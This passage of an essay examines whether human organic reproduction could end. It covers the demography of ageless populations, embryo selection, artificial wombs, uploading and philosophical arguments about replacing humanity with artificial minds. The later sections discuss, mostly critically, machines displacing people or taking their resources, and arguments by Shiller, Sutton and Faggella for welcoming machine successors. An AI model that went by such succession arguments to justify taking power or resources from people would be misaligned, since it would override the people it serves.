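7. So humans who age and suffer as we do stop appearing.

Parents would begin by avoiding diseases such as cystic fibrosis and then move on to temperament. Pearce has informally asked people how naturally happy, out of ten, they would want a future child to be. Most say eight or nine, and a surprising number say ten. If each generation of parents picks a temperament happier than the average, the average rises, and a mood that once seemed normal starts to look like an illness.

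As his main genetic example, he reports that people with two short copies of a certain serotonin gene have an 80% chance of depression after several bad events, compared with 30% for people with the long version. Richard Border and colleagues (2019) later looked for such effects in samples of up to 443,000 people and found no support for them. Depression seems to depend on thousands of variants that each have a very small effect, so parents couldn't choose a cheerful child by choosing one gene. This makes the second step harder, though there would be a thousand years to work on it.

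Pearce concedes that choice alone would not end sexual conception. Teenagers will go on having babies by accident, and billions of people may reject the clinics out of faith or habit. His argument therefore relies on overcrowding. Whether the Earth can hold 15 billion people or 150 billion, he thinks ageless people who keep having children will reach the limit. Travel to other stars would not relieve this for centuries, perhaps millennia. The authorities might have to give everyone long-acting contraceptives from an early age. He finds this sinister, but the only alternative he sees is to ration the treatment for ageing.

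Limiting how many children people have does not determine how they conceive them. A couple who have waited two centuries for permission to have a child could still conceive her through sex. Pearce thinks happy, intelligent people would not take such a chance with so important a birth. That may be true of most couples, but sexual conception would end only if every couple avoided it or the authority forbade it.

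His argument also doesn't rule out pregnancy, since a woman can carry a designed embryo. He expects our descendants to stay organic, and he rejects uploading because he sees no evidence that an ordinary digital computer could be conscious, whatever program it ran. If every step of his argument is right, sexual conception would end and births would become rare, but the few new people would still be made of cells.

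### If nobody died

The fourth step sounds obvious, but it depends on how many children people have. In *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging*, the demographers Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2010) start with the worst case for crowding, in which nobody ever dies. Let *r* be the size of each generation divided by the size of the one before. If every couple has one child, *r* is one half. A starting population *N* then grows to

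*N*(1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …) = *N*/(1 − *r*),

as long as *r* is less than one. With one child per couple, the total approaches 2*N* and never passes it.

Suppose we start with 8 billion young adults, all of them in couples. The table shows how many billion people would be alive later.

| Children per couple | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12 | 15.75 | 15.99 | Approaches 16 |
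| Two | 16 | 48 | 88 | Grows by 8 every generation, without limit |
| Three | 20 | 166 | 1,368 | Each new generation is 1.5 times the last |

Immortal people could therefore go on having children forever without filling the Earth, provided they averaged fewer than two per couple. At South Korea's rate of 0.75, the population would level off at about 13 billion. At a rate of 1.9, it would level off at 160 billion, which is more than the larger of Pearce's two figures.

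Gavrilov and Gavrilova also made projections for Sweden, where women average fewer than two children. The life-extension advocate Max More, in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, summarises them. Sweden had 9 million people in 2005, and without any treatment for ageing the projected population falls by about a third by 2105. The projections with treatment are surprisingly mild:

| Who benefits | Change in population, 2005 to 2105 |
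|---|---|
| Everyone stops ageing at 60 | +22% |
| Death rates after 40 fall to those of ten-year-olds | +47% |
| A tenth of people stop ageing | −28% |
| A tenth at first, then another 1% each year, with the last 5% refusing | −13.5% |

In the first of these, the median man lives to 134 and the median woman to 180. The population still grows slowly because each generation is smaller than the one before. In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* (2018), the two demographers declined to give a figure for the whole world without a special study, but they expected a range of outcomes that would depend mostly on fertility.

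Other researchers have tried to estimate how large the population would become. Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* (2015) describes a simulation in which medicine almost eliminates disease and infertility over 20 years, starting in 2020. The world has 14.8 billion people in 2100, compared with 10.1 billion if medicine improves at the usual pace. Depending on birth rates, the figure could range from 11.6 billion to 20 billion. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reports a similar estimate by S. Jay Olshansky that the population would be about 13 billion instead of 10 billion if everyone became immortal at once.

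In many countries, longer lives would at first only slow population decline. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* finds that at least 28 countries and territories would have more people in 2050 if they matched Japan's death rates than if they immediately raised births to replacement level. Bulgaria, for example, had 6.9 million people in 2021 and is projected to have 5.5 million in 2050. It would have 6.3 million with Japan's death rates and 5.9 million with replacement fertility.

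These results are strong evidence against the fear that ending ageing would quickly overpopulate the planet, but weaker evidence against Pearce, who is thinking in centuries. Olshansky, quoted by More, calculates that an America without deaths would double its population every 53 years at a birth rate of 15 per thousand, or every 80 years at a rate of 10. These rates actually imply 47 and 70 years. Growth at either rate would be slower than during the baby boom after the Second World War, but a population that grew by 1% a year for a thousand years would be about 21,000 times as large.

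Low fertility might also not last if people stopped ageing. Today's parents usually have their children within about 25 years, after which most women can no longer conceive. If people stayed fertile, a couple could have one child every century. At the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 14 children over 1,400 years, and a population of such couples would double roughly every 160 years. So the Earth would fill up if couples kept having children a century apart, but not if they stopped after one, and nobody knows which they would do.

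### How rare is rare?

If the Earth did fill up and people lived for 1,400 years on average, each death would make room for one birth. The average woman could still have two children over her lifetime, because each person would need to be replaced once, however long they lived. But a steady population of 8 billion would have only about 5.7 million births a year, compared with about 132 million now. Only about one person in 78 would be under 18. Many people might go for years without meeting a child, although nearly all could expect to be parents at some point.

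If the population grew to 150 billion, the same lifespans would allow 107 million births a year, not far below the present number. Pearce is therefore right that people would rarely have a child in any given decade of their lives, but births need not be rare across the planet, and most people could still have children.

An authority would have to ration births only if people wanted more children than were needed to replace the people who died. If couples chose to have fewer than two children on average, rationing would be unnecessary.

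### Editing the wish for children

Pearce thinks most people will want both to stay young and to have children, and that the desire for children can be very strong, as the distress of infertile couples shows. To resolve the conflict, he considers using biotechnology to weaken this desire. This could work because the desire has a biological basis, and it would probably be easier than defeating ageing.

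Whether someone would accept the treatment depends on what else she wants. A woman who longs for a child and could have one next year has a good reason to refuse, because after the treatment she wouldn't have the child. But if she is 200 years from the top of a waiting list, the longing won't help her have a child any sooner. She might want to be rid of it for a century or two, and perhaps have a doctor restore it when her turn comes.

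A treatment that completely removed the wish for children would be a poor way to keep a population steady. Ageless people would still die in accidents, so without births the population would slowly disappear. Planners would want people to have a weaker wish for children, or other reasons for having them, such as curiosity or a sense of duty to replace the dead.

Pearce himself objects that selection would favour cheats who kept the wish and had children anyway, as it favoured the lineage that grew by 1% a year. Suppose nobody dies and one couple in a million has three children, while everyone else has none. If the cheats' children all marry other cheats' children, and each generation also has three children per couple, the cheats and their descendants would outnumber the rest in the 32nd generation, after just under a thousand years.

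The cheats would increase much more slowly if enough of their children accepted the treatment. If one child in three did, each cheating couple would have on average two children who kept the wish, and the number of new cheats would stay the same from generation to generation. The treatment might also appeal more to these children than it did to their parents, since they would grow up on a crowded planet among people who had taken it. So editing could hold births down for a long time without being universal, as long as some children of those who refused it accepted it in each generation. It would end organic offspring only if everybody lost every reason to have them.

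### What clinics and laboratories can do

Pearce and Greely both expect conception to move into the clinic, but little of it has so far. Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, reported in 2025 that IVF accounted for 3.1% of British births in 2023, up from 1.3% in 2000. Most of these parents used IVF because they had trouble conceiving, and few were trying to choose a child's traits.

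Doctors can already test IVF embryos for serious disorders caused by a single gene. Some companies also sell scores that add up the effects of thousands of genetic variants to estimate an embryo's risk of common diseases, its adult height or its intelligence. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Cell* that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would add, on average, about 2.5 cm in height or 2.5 IQ points compared with an average embryo from the same batch. The child might still turn out shorter than a sibling with a lower score. In 2024 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics judged there was too little evidence to use such scores in the clinic.

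Greely's forecast depends on giving parents many more embryos to choose from, perhaps a hundred at a time. Law & Liberty's *A Modest Proposal to Create a New Humanity* imagines the profiles they might compare. One embryo has a raised risk of colon cancer and a 60% chance of a very high score in school tests, while another will have strong muscles and go grey early. Greely points out that this is selection, not design, since parents can choose only from combinations of genes they already have. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten embryos will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a hundred will be 2.5, so ten times as many embryos give a gain only about 1.6 times as large.

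Surgeons can't collect a hundred eggs from one woman in an ordinary round of treatment, so laboratories would have to make eggs from other cells. Katsuhiko Hayashi's team reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made eggs from the cells of male mice, although only seven of the 630 resulting embryos became pups. Human eggs are much harder to make. In 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group at Oregon Health & Science University reported in *Nature Communications* that it had replaced the nuclei of donated eggs with those of skin cells, then prompted the eggs to discard half their chromosomes. This produced 82 usable eggs. About 9% of them reached the stage at which a clinic might transfer an embryo, but all of those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The researchers expected to need at least another decade before trying the method in patients. It also requires a donated egg for every egg it makes,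 so it would not by itself supply the hundred embryos that Greely has in mind.

Designing children would require editing their genes. He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. When Michael Zuccaro and colleagues (2020, *Cell*) cut a gene in human embryos, some of the embryos lost much or all of the chromosome that carried it. Peter Visscher and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) calculated that changing a fairly small number of genetic variants could greatly lower a person's risk of heart disease, depression and several other conditions if editing were safe and scientists knew which variants were responsible, neither of which is true yet. In May 2025, several international societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on editing that children would inherit.

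Replacing pregnancy looks further away than replacing sexual conception. In 2017 a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in bags of fluid for up to four weeks. Doctors hope to use similar devices for babies born at about 22 to 24 weeks, who now often die. At the start of pregnancy, laboratories have grown human embryos for about two weeks, which is also the limit that law or scientific guidelines have set in many countries. Jacob Hanna's group in Israel has grown mouse embryos outside the womb for about six days, from shortly after the implantation stage until their organs were forming. For humans, that leaves about 20 weeks of pregnancy that no machine can replace, including the months in which the organs form.

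By the end of 2025, no team had reported the birth of a child who came from a laboratory-made egg or developed entirely outside a womb. This doesn't refute a forecast about the next thousand years. But Greely's forecast for 2036 to 2056 looks too early even if the science goes well, because millions of couples who could conceive for free would also have to prefer a clinic.

### From flesh to software

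None of this technology could end organic reproduction, because all of it produces organic offspring. IEET's *The Fork on the Road for Homo Futura* describes two opposed directions in transhumanism. One is to modify our genes, as Pearce recommends. The other, which Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil took, is to leave behind the bodies we were born with.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that opens the skull of a conscious patient. It scans a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the program, and when he can no longer tell them apart, the surgeon removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer. At the end, the skull is empty and the patient's mind runs on a computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body. Moravec believed that a person is the pattern of what goes on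 in the brain, so in his view the patient has survived. The book's title refers to intelligent machines in general, which he regarded as humanity's offspring.

Kurzweil expects humans to merge with artificial intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that people would add more and more of it to their brains, and that the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

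Machines might also produce descendants without any person becoming a machine. A page from the SETI Institute, which searches for intelligence beyond Earth, suggests that a civilisation is likely to build intelligent machines within a century or two of inventing radio. It also suggests that these machines will design their own superior descendants instead of relying on Darwinian evolution.

To get from these ideas to the end of organic offspring, one needs several further premises:

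1. Uploading works, or machines become able to replace people in some other way.
2. People come to believe that an upload would be the same person, or would preserve what matters to them.
3. They also believe that it would be conscious.
4. Uploads and machines create new minds as software, and don't want organic children as well.
5. Everyone takes this route, or those who decline stop having children.

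The premises about identity and consciousness concern what people believe, because their beliefs will affect their choices. A farmer who thinks that the surgeon would kill him and start up a stranger with his memories will refuse the operation. Whether he is right doesn't affect the forecast, but it greatly affects what the outcome would mean. If Pearce is right that such programs feel nothing, and people are persuaded anyway by how lifelike they seem, organic reproduction could end and human experience would end with it.

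The merger that Kurzweil predicts could happen even if the fourth premise is false. Suppose the artificial part of a woman's mind becomes a billion times as powerful as her brain. Her brain would be a tiny share of her mind, but it wouldn't have shrunk, and she may still have a womb and be able to have a baby. People who had fully uploaded their minds would have no womb, but they could ask a laboratory to grow a child from stored cells if they wanted one.

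*The Fork on the Road for Homo Futura* compares our choice with that of a traveller in 1900 who could buy either a horse or a car, and says the horse was doomed. Horses were doomed as a means of transport, but tens of millions still exist and breed in the usual way, because some people need them for work and others like them.

### One village is enough

The least plausible premise is that everyone would take the same route. In *Transhumanism and Adaptive Radiation*, Nielsen (2015) argues that both sides of the debate about transhumanism wrongly assume people would all choose alike. Some assume that anyone who could overcome a human limit would do so, and others that nobody would really want to. He argues that tight constraints have so far pushed people into similar lives, and that as technology loosens them, different groups will make different choices and their histories will diverge.

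Organic reproduction would end only if every group stopped having children. The Amish of North America, who reject many of the technologies their neighbours use, number about 400,000. They have large families, and their population has doubled roughly every 20 years. If everyone else uploaded and the Amish kept having babies, organic reproduction would continue as a minority practice. Even a few thousand people who only replaced themselves in each generation would be enough to sustain it.

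If 200 communities decide independently whether to give up organic reproduction, and each has a 98% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. The same applies to ending sexual conception and pregnancy, since one community that refused the clinics could keep both going.

In *Robot* (1999), Moravec himself imagined that Earth might become a kind of reserve where ordinary humans could live under their own laws, while anyone who wanted to enhance themselves beyond a certain limit would have to leave the planet. Organic reproduction would continue for as long as the reserve lasted.

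The calculation fails if something affects all the communities at once. A war or an engineered disease might kill everyone, a world government might ban unlicensed births, or machines might take the land and energy that organic people need. The competition Moravec described could lead machines to take these resources even if none of them wished people harm. But in all these cases, people would be prevented from reproducing organically rather than giving it up for something better. Anyone who predicts that organic reproduction will end by choice has to explain why every community, however small, would give it up.

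## The ethics of ending or replacing human reproduction

A village could stop having babies in three different ways. In a chosen transition, every couple decides against organic children, perhaps because they would rather upload themselves or raise artificial ones. In an enforced transition, a government limits or forbids births. In a displacement, machines take the land and energy that the villagers' children would have needed. The villagers would have nobody to blame for a chosen transition, but they could blame their government for an enforced one, and the machines or the people who built them for a displacement.

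### Choosing the best child

In *Procreative Beneficence* (2001), the philosopher Julian Savulescu argued that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one they expect to have the best life. If IVF gives a couple two embryos that differ only in their risk of asthma, he thinks they have a moral reason to pick the one with the lower risk. The reason has to be that a better life is a better outcome even when a different person lives it, because the other child would probably enjoy her life and so wouldn't be better off unborn. He thinks other people may try to persuade the couple, but shouldn't force them.

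If clinics became safe and cheap, this principle would give parents a reason not to conceive through sex, but they could weigh it against other reasons. A couple could sensibly decide that a slightly lower risk of asthma isn't worth weeks of injections.

Which life is best also depends on how other people behave. In his BLTC talk, Pearce asks how many parents would choose genes that make a child more likely to be gay while prejudice persists. If few did, those genes might die out, and parents trying to protect their own children would together be giving in to the prejudice. Kartal Soysal is more worried by a later version of the principle, which asks parents to consider society's benefit as well as the child's. A government could use that version to call natural conception irresponsible.

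### Designed by somebody else

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) raised a different objection in *The Future of Human Nature*. Suppose two parents give their daughter genes for musical talent because they want a pianist. If they had sent her to lessons instead, she could have argued with them at 14 and quit, but she can't argue with a decision they made before she existed. Habermas feared she would find it harder to see herself as the author of her own life and as her parents' equal. He made an exception for preventing severe disease, because parents can assume any child would agree to it.

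However, nobody chooses their own genome. A girl who inherited the same talent by chance couldn't give it back either, and both girls could choose careers that don't use it. Habermas answers that only the designed girl's talent reflects her parents' plans for her. This is a good reason not to design children for a particular career, but a weak reason not to give them healthy lungs or a steady temper, which would help with almost any plan they might make.

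Kartal Soysal adds that parents who select a child's traits may come to judge the child as a product that has to meet a standard. Parents already feel disappointed when children fall short of their expectations, but paying for a particular result would probably make this worse. She also points out that future children can't give informed consent. That is true of every child ever conceived, so it can't count against designed children alone.

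### Freedom from pregnancy

The feminist Shulamith Firestone (1970) argued in *The Dialectic of Sex* that women's subordination began with their part in reproduction. She called pregnancy barbaric and hoped that technology would free women from it, but warned that men might control the technology and use it against women. Pregnancy is still dangerous. The World Health Organization estimates that about 260,000 women died during or soon after pregnancy in 2023. Better care could prevent most of these deaths without an artificial womb, but many women would still be glad to avoid the pain of pregnancy and childbirth and the interruption to their work.

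Kartal Soysal thinks transhumanists treat the male body as normal and motherhood as a burden. In her view, people had to cooperate to raise human babies because they are so helpless, and much of human culture grew out of this cooperation. She complains that transhumanists don't explain what women's lives would be like once technology had freed them from bearing and raising children.

Most of the benefits she describes come from looking after a child, which fathers and adoptive parents do too, as would parents who used an artificial womb. Her point about whose experience sets the standard is stronger. If artificial wombs became common, an employer might abolish maternity leave on the grounds that nobody needed to be pregnant. A woman who wanted to carry her own child would then have lost that choice because of a technology that was supposed to give her more options.

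An essay in The New Atlantis criticises transhumanists for treating such changes as purely a matter of individual choice. It notes that people who decline enhancement are told not to expect much consideration from those who accept it. A transition is fully voluntary only if people who refuse can still get work, medical care and school places for their children.

### When a government limits births

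Pearce admits a world without ageing may need "central and unavoidably intrusive control" of reproduction. He hopes voters would hold the authorities to account, but he expects some people to have children illegally, as people did in China. China's one-child policy, in force from around 1980 to 2015, led to forced abortions and sterilisations. It also encouraged parents to abort girls, and by the 2000s nearly 120 boys were born for every 100 girls.

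Pearce suggests that reproductive control need not distress anyone, because biotechnology could have removed the capacity for distress by then. But preventing distress doesn't solve the ethical problem. If a government sterilised a woman against her will and then gave her a drug that stopped her minding, both the sterilisation and the drugging would wrong her.

If ageless people wanted more children than the Earth had room for, each extra child would take food or living space from someone else. Procreative liberty, the freedom to decide whether and when to have children, would then conflict with the claims of people already alive. But a couple's claim to a first child is much stronger than their claim to a sixth. A limit on births would be easier to justify if it let everyone have at least one child, and if taxes and free contraception had failed to lower the birth rate enough.

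The philosopher John K. Davis (2018) proposes a milder arrangement in *New Methuselahs*. People could have life-extending treatment if they agreed to have few children, and anyone who wanted a large family could refuse the treatment. John Harris (2002) lists similar possibilities in *Intimations of Immortality*. A government could charge a large "immortality tax", or treat only people who accepted sterilisation. It might limit people treated as embryos to one child, or require them to reverse the treatment before having more.

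Davis's condition leaves people more freedom than compulsory contraception for everyone, but someone still has to enforce it. If a woman aged 300 breaks her agreement by having a third child, stopping her treatment would let her age and die, though she would probably live long enough to raise the child. A fine would be less harsh, but the rich could then afford both long lives and large families. People who were given the treatment as embryos never made the agreement, so a government couldn't accuse them of breaking it.

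Harris points out that treatments that lengthen life may begin as treatments for cancer, heart disease and dementia, and that it may be impossible to provide the cure without the extra years. Davis's condition would then apply to ordinary medicine, where it is much harder to impose than on a luxury. A doctor enforcing it might have to let a mother of four die of a cancer that a single injection would have prevented.

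### Long lives or more lives

Even if everyone willingly accepted a limit on births, many possible people would never be born. Suppose an island has room for 100 people. Over a thousand years, it could be home to 1,250 people who each live for 80 years, or 100 people who each live for 1,000. Both add up to 100,000 years of life. Harris asks whether only the number of years matters, or also how many people get to live them. The blog post *Is death bad?* (2018) points out that shorter lives can be the better choice even if long lives never become miserable. The long lives only have to be worse, on average, than the lives of the children who would have been born instead.

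The philosopher Peter Singer (1991) used this kind of comparison in *Research into Aging*. He imagined a drug that doubles lifespan but makes the second half of life somewhat less enjoyable than the first. If the population can't grow, people who take the drug leave room for only half as many births. Suppose a year is worth 10 units before age 75 and 8 afterwards. Over 150 years, two people living one after the other would have a total of 1,500 units, and one long-lived person would have 1,350. Singer concluded that it would be better not to develop the drug.

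The result depends on the extra years being worse. Someone who dies at 80 may have spent 35% of her life growing up (18 years) or in decline (10 years). If she lived to 1,000, the same 28 years would be less than 3% of her life. Long lives would then be better than short ones if healthy adulthood is the best part of life, and worse if childhood is.

Singer's comparison also treats the years a living person would lose as interchangeable with years that people who don't yet exist would live. Harris observes that choosing not to create future people harms no one. A 75-year-old who can't get the drug, however, is harmed. Anyone who thinks that using contraception doesn't wrong the children it prevents has a reason to give her claim priority.

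The living may still want there to be children. Temkin (2008), in *Is Living Longer Living Better?*, concludes that we should prefer ongoing reproduction to immortality and think carefully before pursuing some kinds of research. According to Kartal Soysal, Temkin believes endless life isn't worth losing babies, children and renewal. Temkin told Public Ethics Radio that we don't yet know whether living longer would be living better. His worry doesn't require the unborn to have any claims, since a grandmother can miss having children around for her own sake. But an ageless society would usually have few children rather than none.

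Harris also wants new people to keep arriving, because they bring new ideas. If too few arrived, a society might turn to what he calls "generational cleansing", which means deciding how long each generation should live and then making sure that people died on time. Harris finds it hard to see how any society that values life could justify killing people who want to live. He compares programming their cells to start ageing at 1,000 to giving them a slow poison. He also rejects the "fair innings" argument that people have had their share of life at 70, since Nelson Mandela was past 70 when he left prison. Term limits would make room for younger people without killing older ones.

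### Shiller's case for replacement

Singer compared human lives with other human lives. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), compares them with artificial ones. He extends Savulescu's principle by arguing that parents who should choose the child with the best life should choose an artificial child if its life would be better. His argument goes roughly as follows:

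1. People will be able to create artificial minds that share every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness.
2. Designers could leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy, so artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans.
3. Resources are limited, and would support better lives if artificial creatures used them instead of humans.
4. If we can greatly benefit future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
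5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort.
6. So we should let humanity die out and leave our resources to artificial creatures.

Shiller proposes a voluntary transition, without killing, suicide or force, in which each human generation could be smaller than the last. He allows that people may have a right to have natural children, and he calls replacement "the good and decent thing" to do without saying that it is a duty. Someone else, however, might use the same premises to excuse displacing humans against their will.

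The first premise is the most uncertain. Shiller briefly defends it by arguing that engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do. He thinks that if they connected enough artificial neurons in the right way, the result would behave like a person, and we would be under considerable pressure to believe that it also had experiences. Developers have begun to take this possibility seriously. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, though it said it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status.

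Even conscious machines might not have good lives. The second premise assumes that designers would build them for the machines' own benefit. But a company might prefer a worker that never wants a day off, and wouldn't necessarily check whether it was happy. Habermas's worry also applies much more strongly here, because the designers would choose the machine's whole character, including whether it minded having been designed.

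Some people object that struggle makes life worthwhile, but Shiller says designers could include whatever struggles are good for a creature, even a tendency to fail in love. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. He thinks it would be easier to design new creatures from scratch, and improved humans would still need farmland and food. If humans add to the world's diversity, he would let a few small human communities continue.

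That concession could go much further. Shiller is thinking about the resources of one planet. If artificial creatures could live elsewhere in space, leaving the whole Earth to humans would hardly reduce the number of good lives. The third premise therefore supports replacing humanity only as long as humans and artificial creatures both have to live on Earth.

### Do possible beings have claims?

Shiller defends the fourth premise by starting with a principle most people accept. Suppose a generation enriches itself by badly polluting the planet. Under a different energy policy, different couples would have met, and the people who later suffer from the pollution would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, the polluters haven't made any of them worse off. Yet the pollution seems wrong, because it makes the future worse for whoever lives in it. Shiller finds no good reason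 to accept this but deny that we should make the future better when we can.

He adds that most large policies help some future people and harm others. If only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything. This is a good argument for giving some weight to future benefits, but it doesn't show that these benefits count as much as harms, or enough to justify ending humanity.

The philosopher Jan Narveson would reject the premise, because he held that we should make people happy, not make happy people. On this view, an artificial creature that nobody builds has no complaint, because it never exists. But Narveson has to explain what is wrong with the pollution, since its victims have no complaint of that kind either.

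Accepting Shiller's principle also means accepting some unwelcome results. Shiller suggests in a footnote that replacing all animal life on Earth would be about as plausible as replacing humans. The artificial creatures would also have to be replaced as soon as anyone could design better ones, and so would their successors. He acknowledges that readers can treat his conclusion as evidence that one of his assumptions is false.

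### What the living are owed

The fifth premise depends on the assumption that dying out would harm living people comparatively little. But billions of them want children and grandchildren. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose work Torres discusses, thinks that many people would lose interest in much of what they value if they knew humanity was about to end. For example, a doctor might see less point in starting a forty-year study of heart disease if nobody would be left to benefit.

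Shiller answers that the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that such offspring could make people's lives more meaningful, partly because something like human life would continue after those people died. A composer might be glad that artificial beings would still play her quartets. This would reduce the loss for some people. But Danaher's argument supports adding artificial offspring to the world, which people could do while still having human children.

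Shiller compares loyalty to our own species with bias in favour of our own sex or race. Bernard Williams had rejected this comparison in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined benevolent aliens with good impartial reasons for taking over the Earth, and thought people could resist them out of loyalty to humanity without making any mistake. In his view, it would be natural to ask anyone who helped the aliens whose side they were on.

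Loyalty has limits, though. A father may rescue his own child before a stranger's, but he may not take the stranger's child's kidney to save his son. Similarly, loyalty to humans can justify keeping a home for them, especially if there is plenty of room elsewhere, but not enslaving conscious machines or leaving them without power.

Consent is harder to obtain than Shiller suggests. If 99% of couples decide to have no organic children, they give up only their own family lines. A majority vote to end humanity would therefore force the transition on people who had not chosen it.

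### Dying out and being gone

Torres separates two things that might be bad about human extinction. One is going extinct, which is the process by which people die out. The other is being extinct, which is the state of affairs afterwards. They differ roughly as dying differs from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be terrible if it involved killing people or making them suffer. Torres divides opinions about the rest into three groups:

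- Equivalence views: extinction is only as bad as the process. If everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered, it wouldn't be bad.
- Further-loss views: being extinct is bad as well, because the future would lose something of value.
- Pro-extinctionist views: being extinct would be better than continuing, although most people who believe this still oppose killing.

Derek Parfit, who held a further-loss view, thought the difference between peace and a war that killed 99% of people was much smaller than the difference between that war and one that killed everyone. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that if humanity lasted another ten million years with a constant population, about 500 trillion more people could live. Someone who counts these lives will regard even a painless, unanimous decision to stop having children as a disaster. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick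 called such a decision "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres mostly favours an equivalence view, on which the main thing wrong with a displacement is its violence.

If machines took humanity's place, some of the further losses might not occur:

| What extinction might lose | If the successors are conscious | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Future happiness | They could have it instead | Lost |
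| A complete science | They could finish it | They could record it, but nobody would understand it |
| Beings who care about right and wrong | They could be such beings | Lost |
| Human singing, friendship and jokes | Lost, unless they take them up | Lost, even if they copy the behaviour |
| Memory of the dead | They could remember | Only records remain |

Torres warns that people who promise to prevent "human extinction" may mean different things by the term. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include a superintelligence that had killed everyone. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. By these definitions, humanity could survive the death of the last biological human. People who support a campaign against extinction because they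 want grandchildren may not realise this.

### Successors as offspring

Some people look forward to machine successors. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that succession is inevitable. He reasoned that humanity has no unified government or agreed view of what should happen, that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said we can choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring and be proud of them.

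The last step of Sutton's argument is doubtful, because the most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent. The first step also supports his conclusion less than he needs, because countries agreed to stop making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer even though they have no common government. Even if succession were inevitable, some forms of it could be worse than others. Patel objected that the Nazis were human too, and that we would be very worried about handing power to a future generation of them. If we think of machines as our children, we have a reason to care how they turn out.

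The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella is more selective. He wants people to build what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future instead of us. It would have to be conscious and able to keep discovering new kinds of value. This standard rules out a machine that covers the galaxy in paperclips. In 2025, he held a symposium in San Francisco for AI researchers and others to discuss what would make a successor worthy. But some people would never gladly hand over the future, and Faggella can't agree to it on their behalf.

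Torres objects to what the physicist Max Tegmark has called "digital eugenics", and suggests that some forms of transhumanism and related movements are themselves pro-extinctionist. The pro-extinctionist label fits anyone who wants machines to replace our species, even if they don't want anyone to suffer, but not people who want to live alongside artificial minds. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Vox about young AI scientists who thought it unethical to have a "bio baby", because parents become committed to their child instead of to the AI of the future.

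### Successors that feel nothing

Sutton's and Faggella's hopes look very different if the successors aren't conscious. The successors might write symphonies and thank each other for performing them without experiencing anything. Pearce thinks digital minds would lack consciousness in this way. Shiller accepts that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that a machine was conscious, but points out that this leaves the moral question open. Someone who opposes replacement only because they think machines feel nothing would have to reconsider if machines turned out to feel a great deal.

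Doubt about whether artificial creatures would be conscious can be a reason to delay replacing humanity. Suppose humanity's future on Earth is worth 1 unit, and replacing humanity with artificial creatures would make the future worth 10 if they were conscious and 0 if they weren't. If the chance that they are conscious is 30%, replacing humanity now has an expected value of 3, which is better than never replacing it. But suppose researchers could settle the question by studying it for a century, out of a future of 10,000 years, and humanity would be replaced only if the creatures were conscious. Waiting would then have an expected value of about 3.67, because it avoids a mistake that can't be undone and delays any gain for only 1% of the future.

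If nobody could ever find out whether the machines were conscious, waiting would bring no such benefit. The calculation would then favour replacing humanity whenever the chance of consciousness was above 10%, or even at one in a million if the machines' promised lives were good enough. Shiller's principle doesn't commit him to such a gamble, since it requires sacrifices only when the benefit is within our power to provide. If we can't tell whether anyone would receive the benefit, we don't know that we can provide it.

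The creatures might also be conscious and miserable, which would be worse than if they felt nothing. If a machine were trained to sound cheerful, its makers could miss its misery, and copying it a billion times would multiply the suffering. Keeping only a few small human communities, as Shiller suggests, would be a poor safeguard against either mistake, because the communities would depend on the machines for protection and might be unable to take back the planet.
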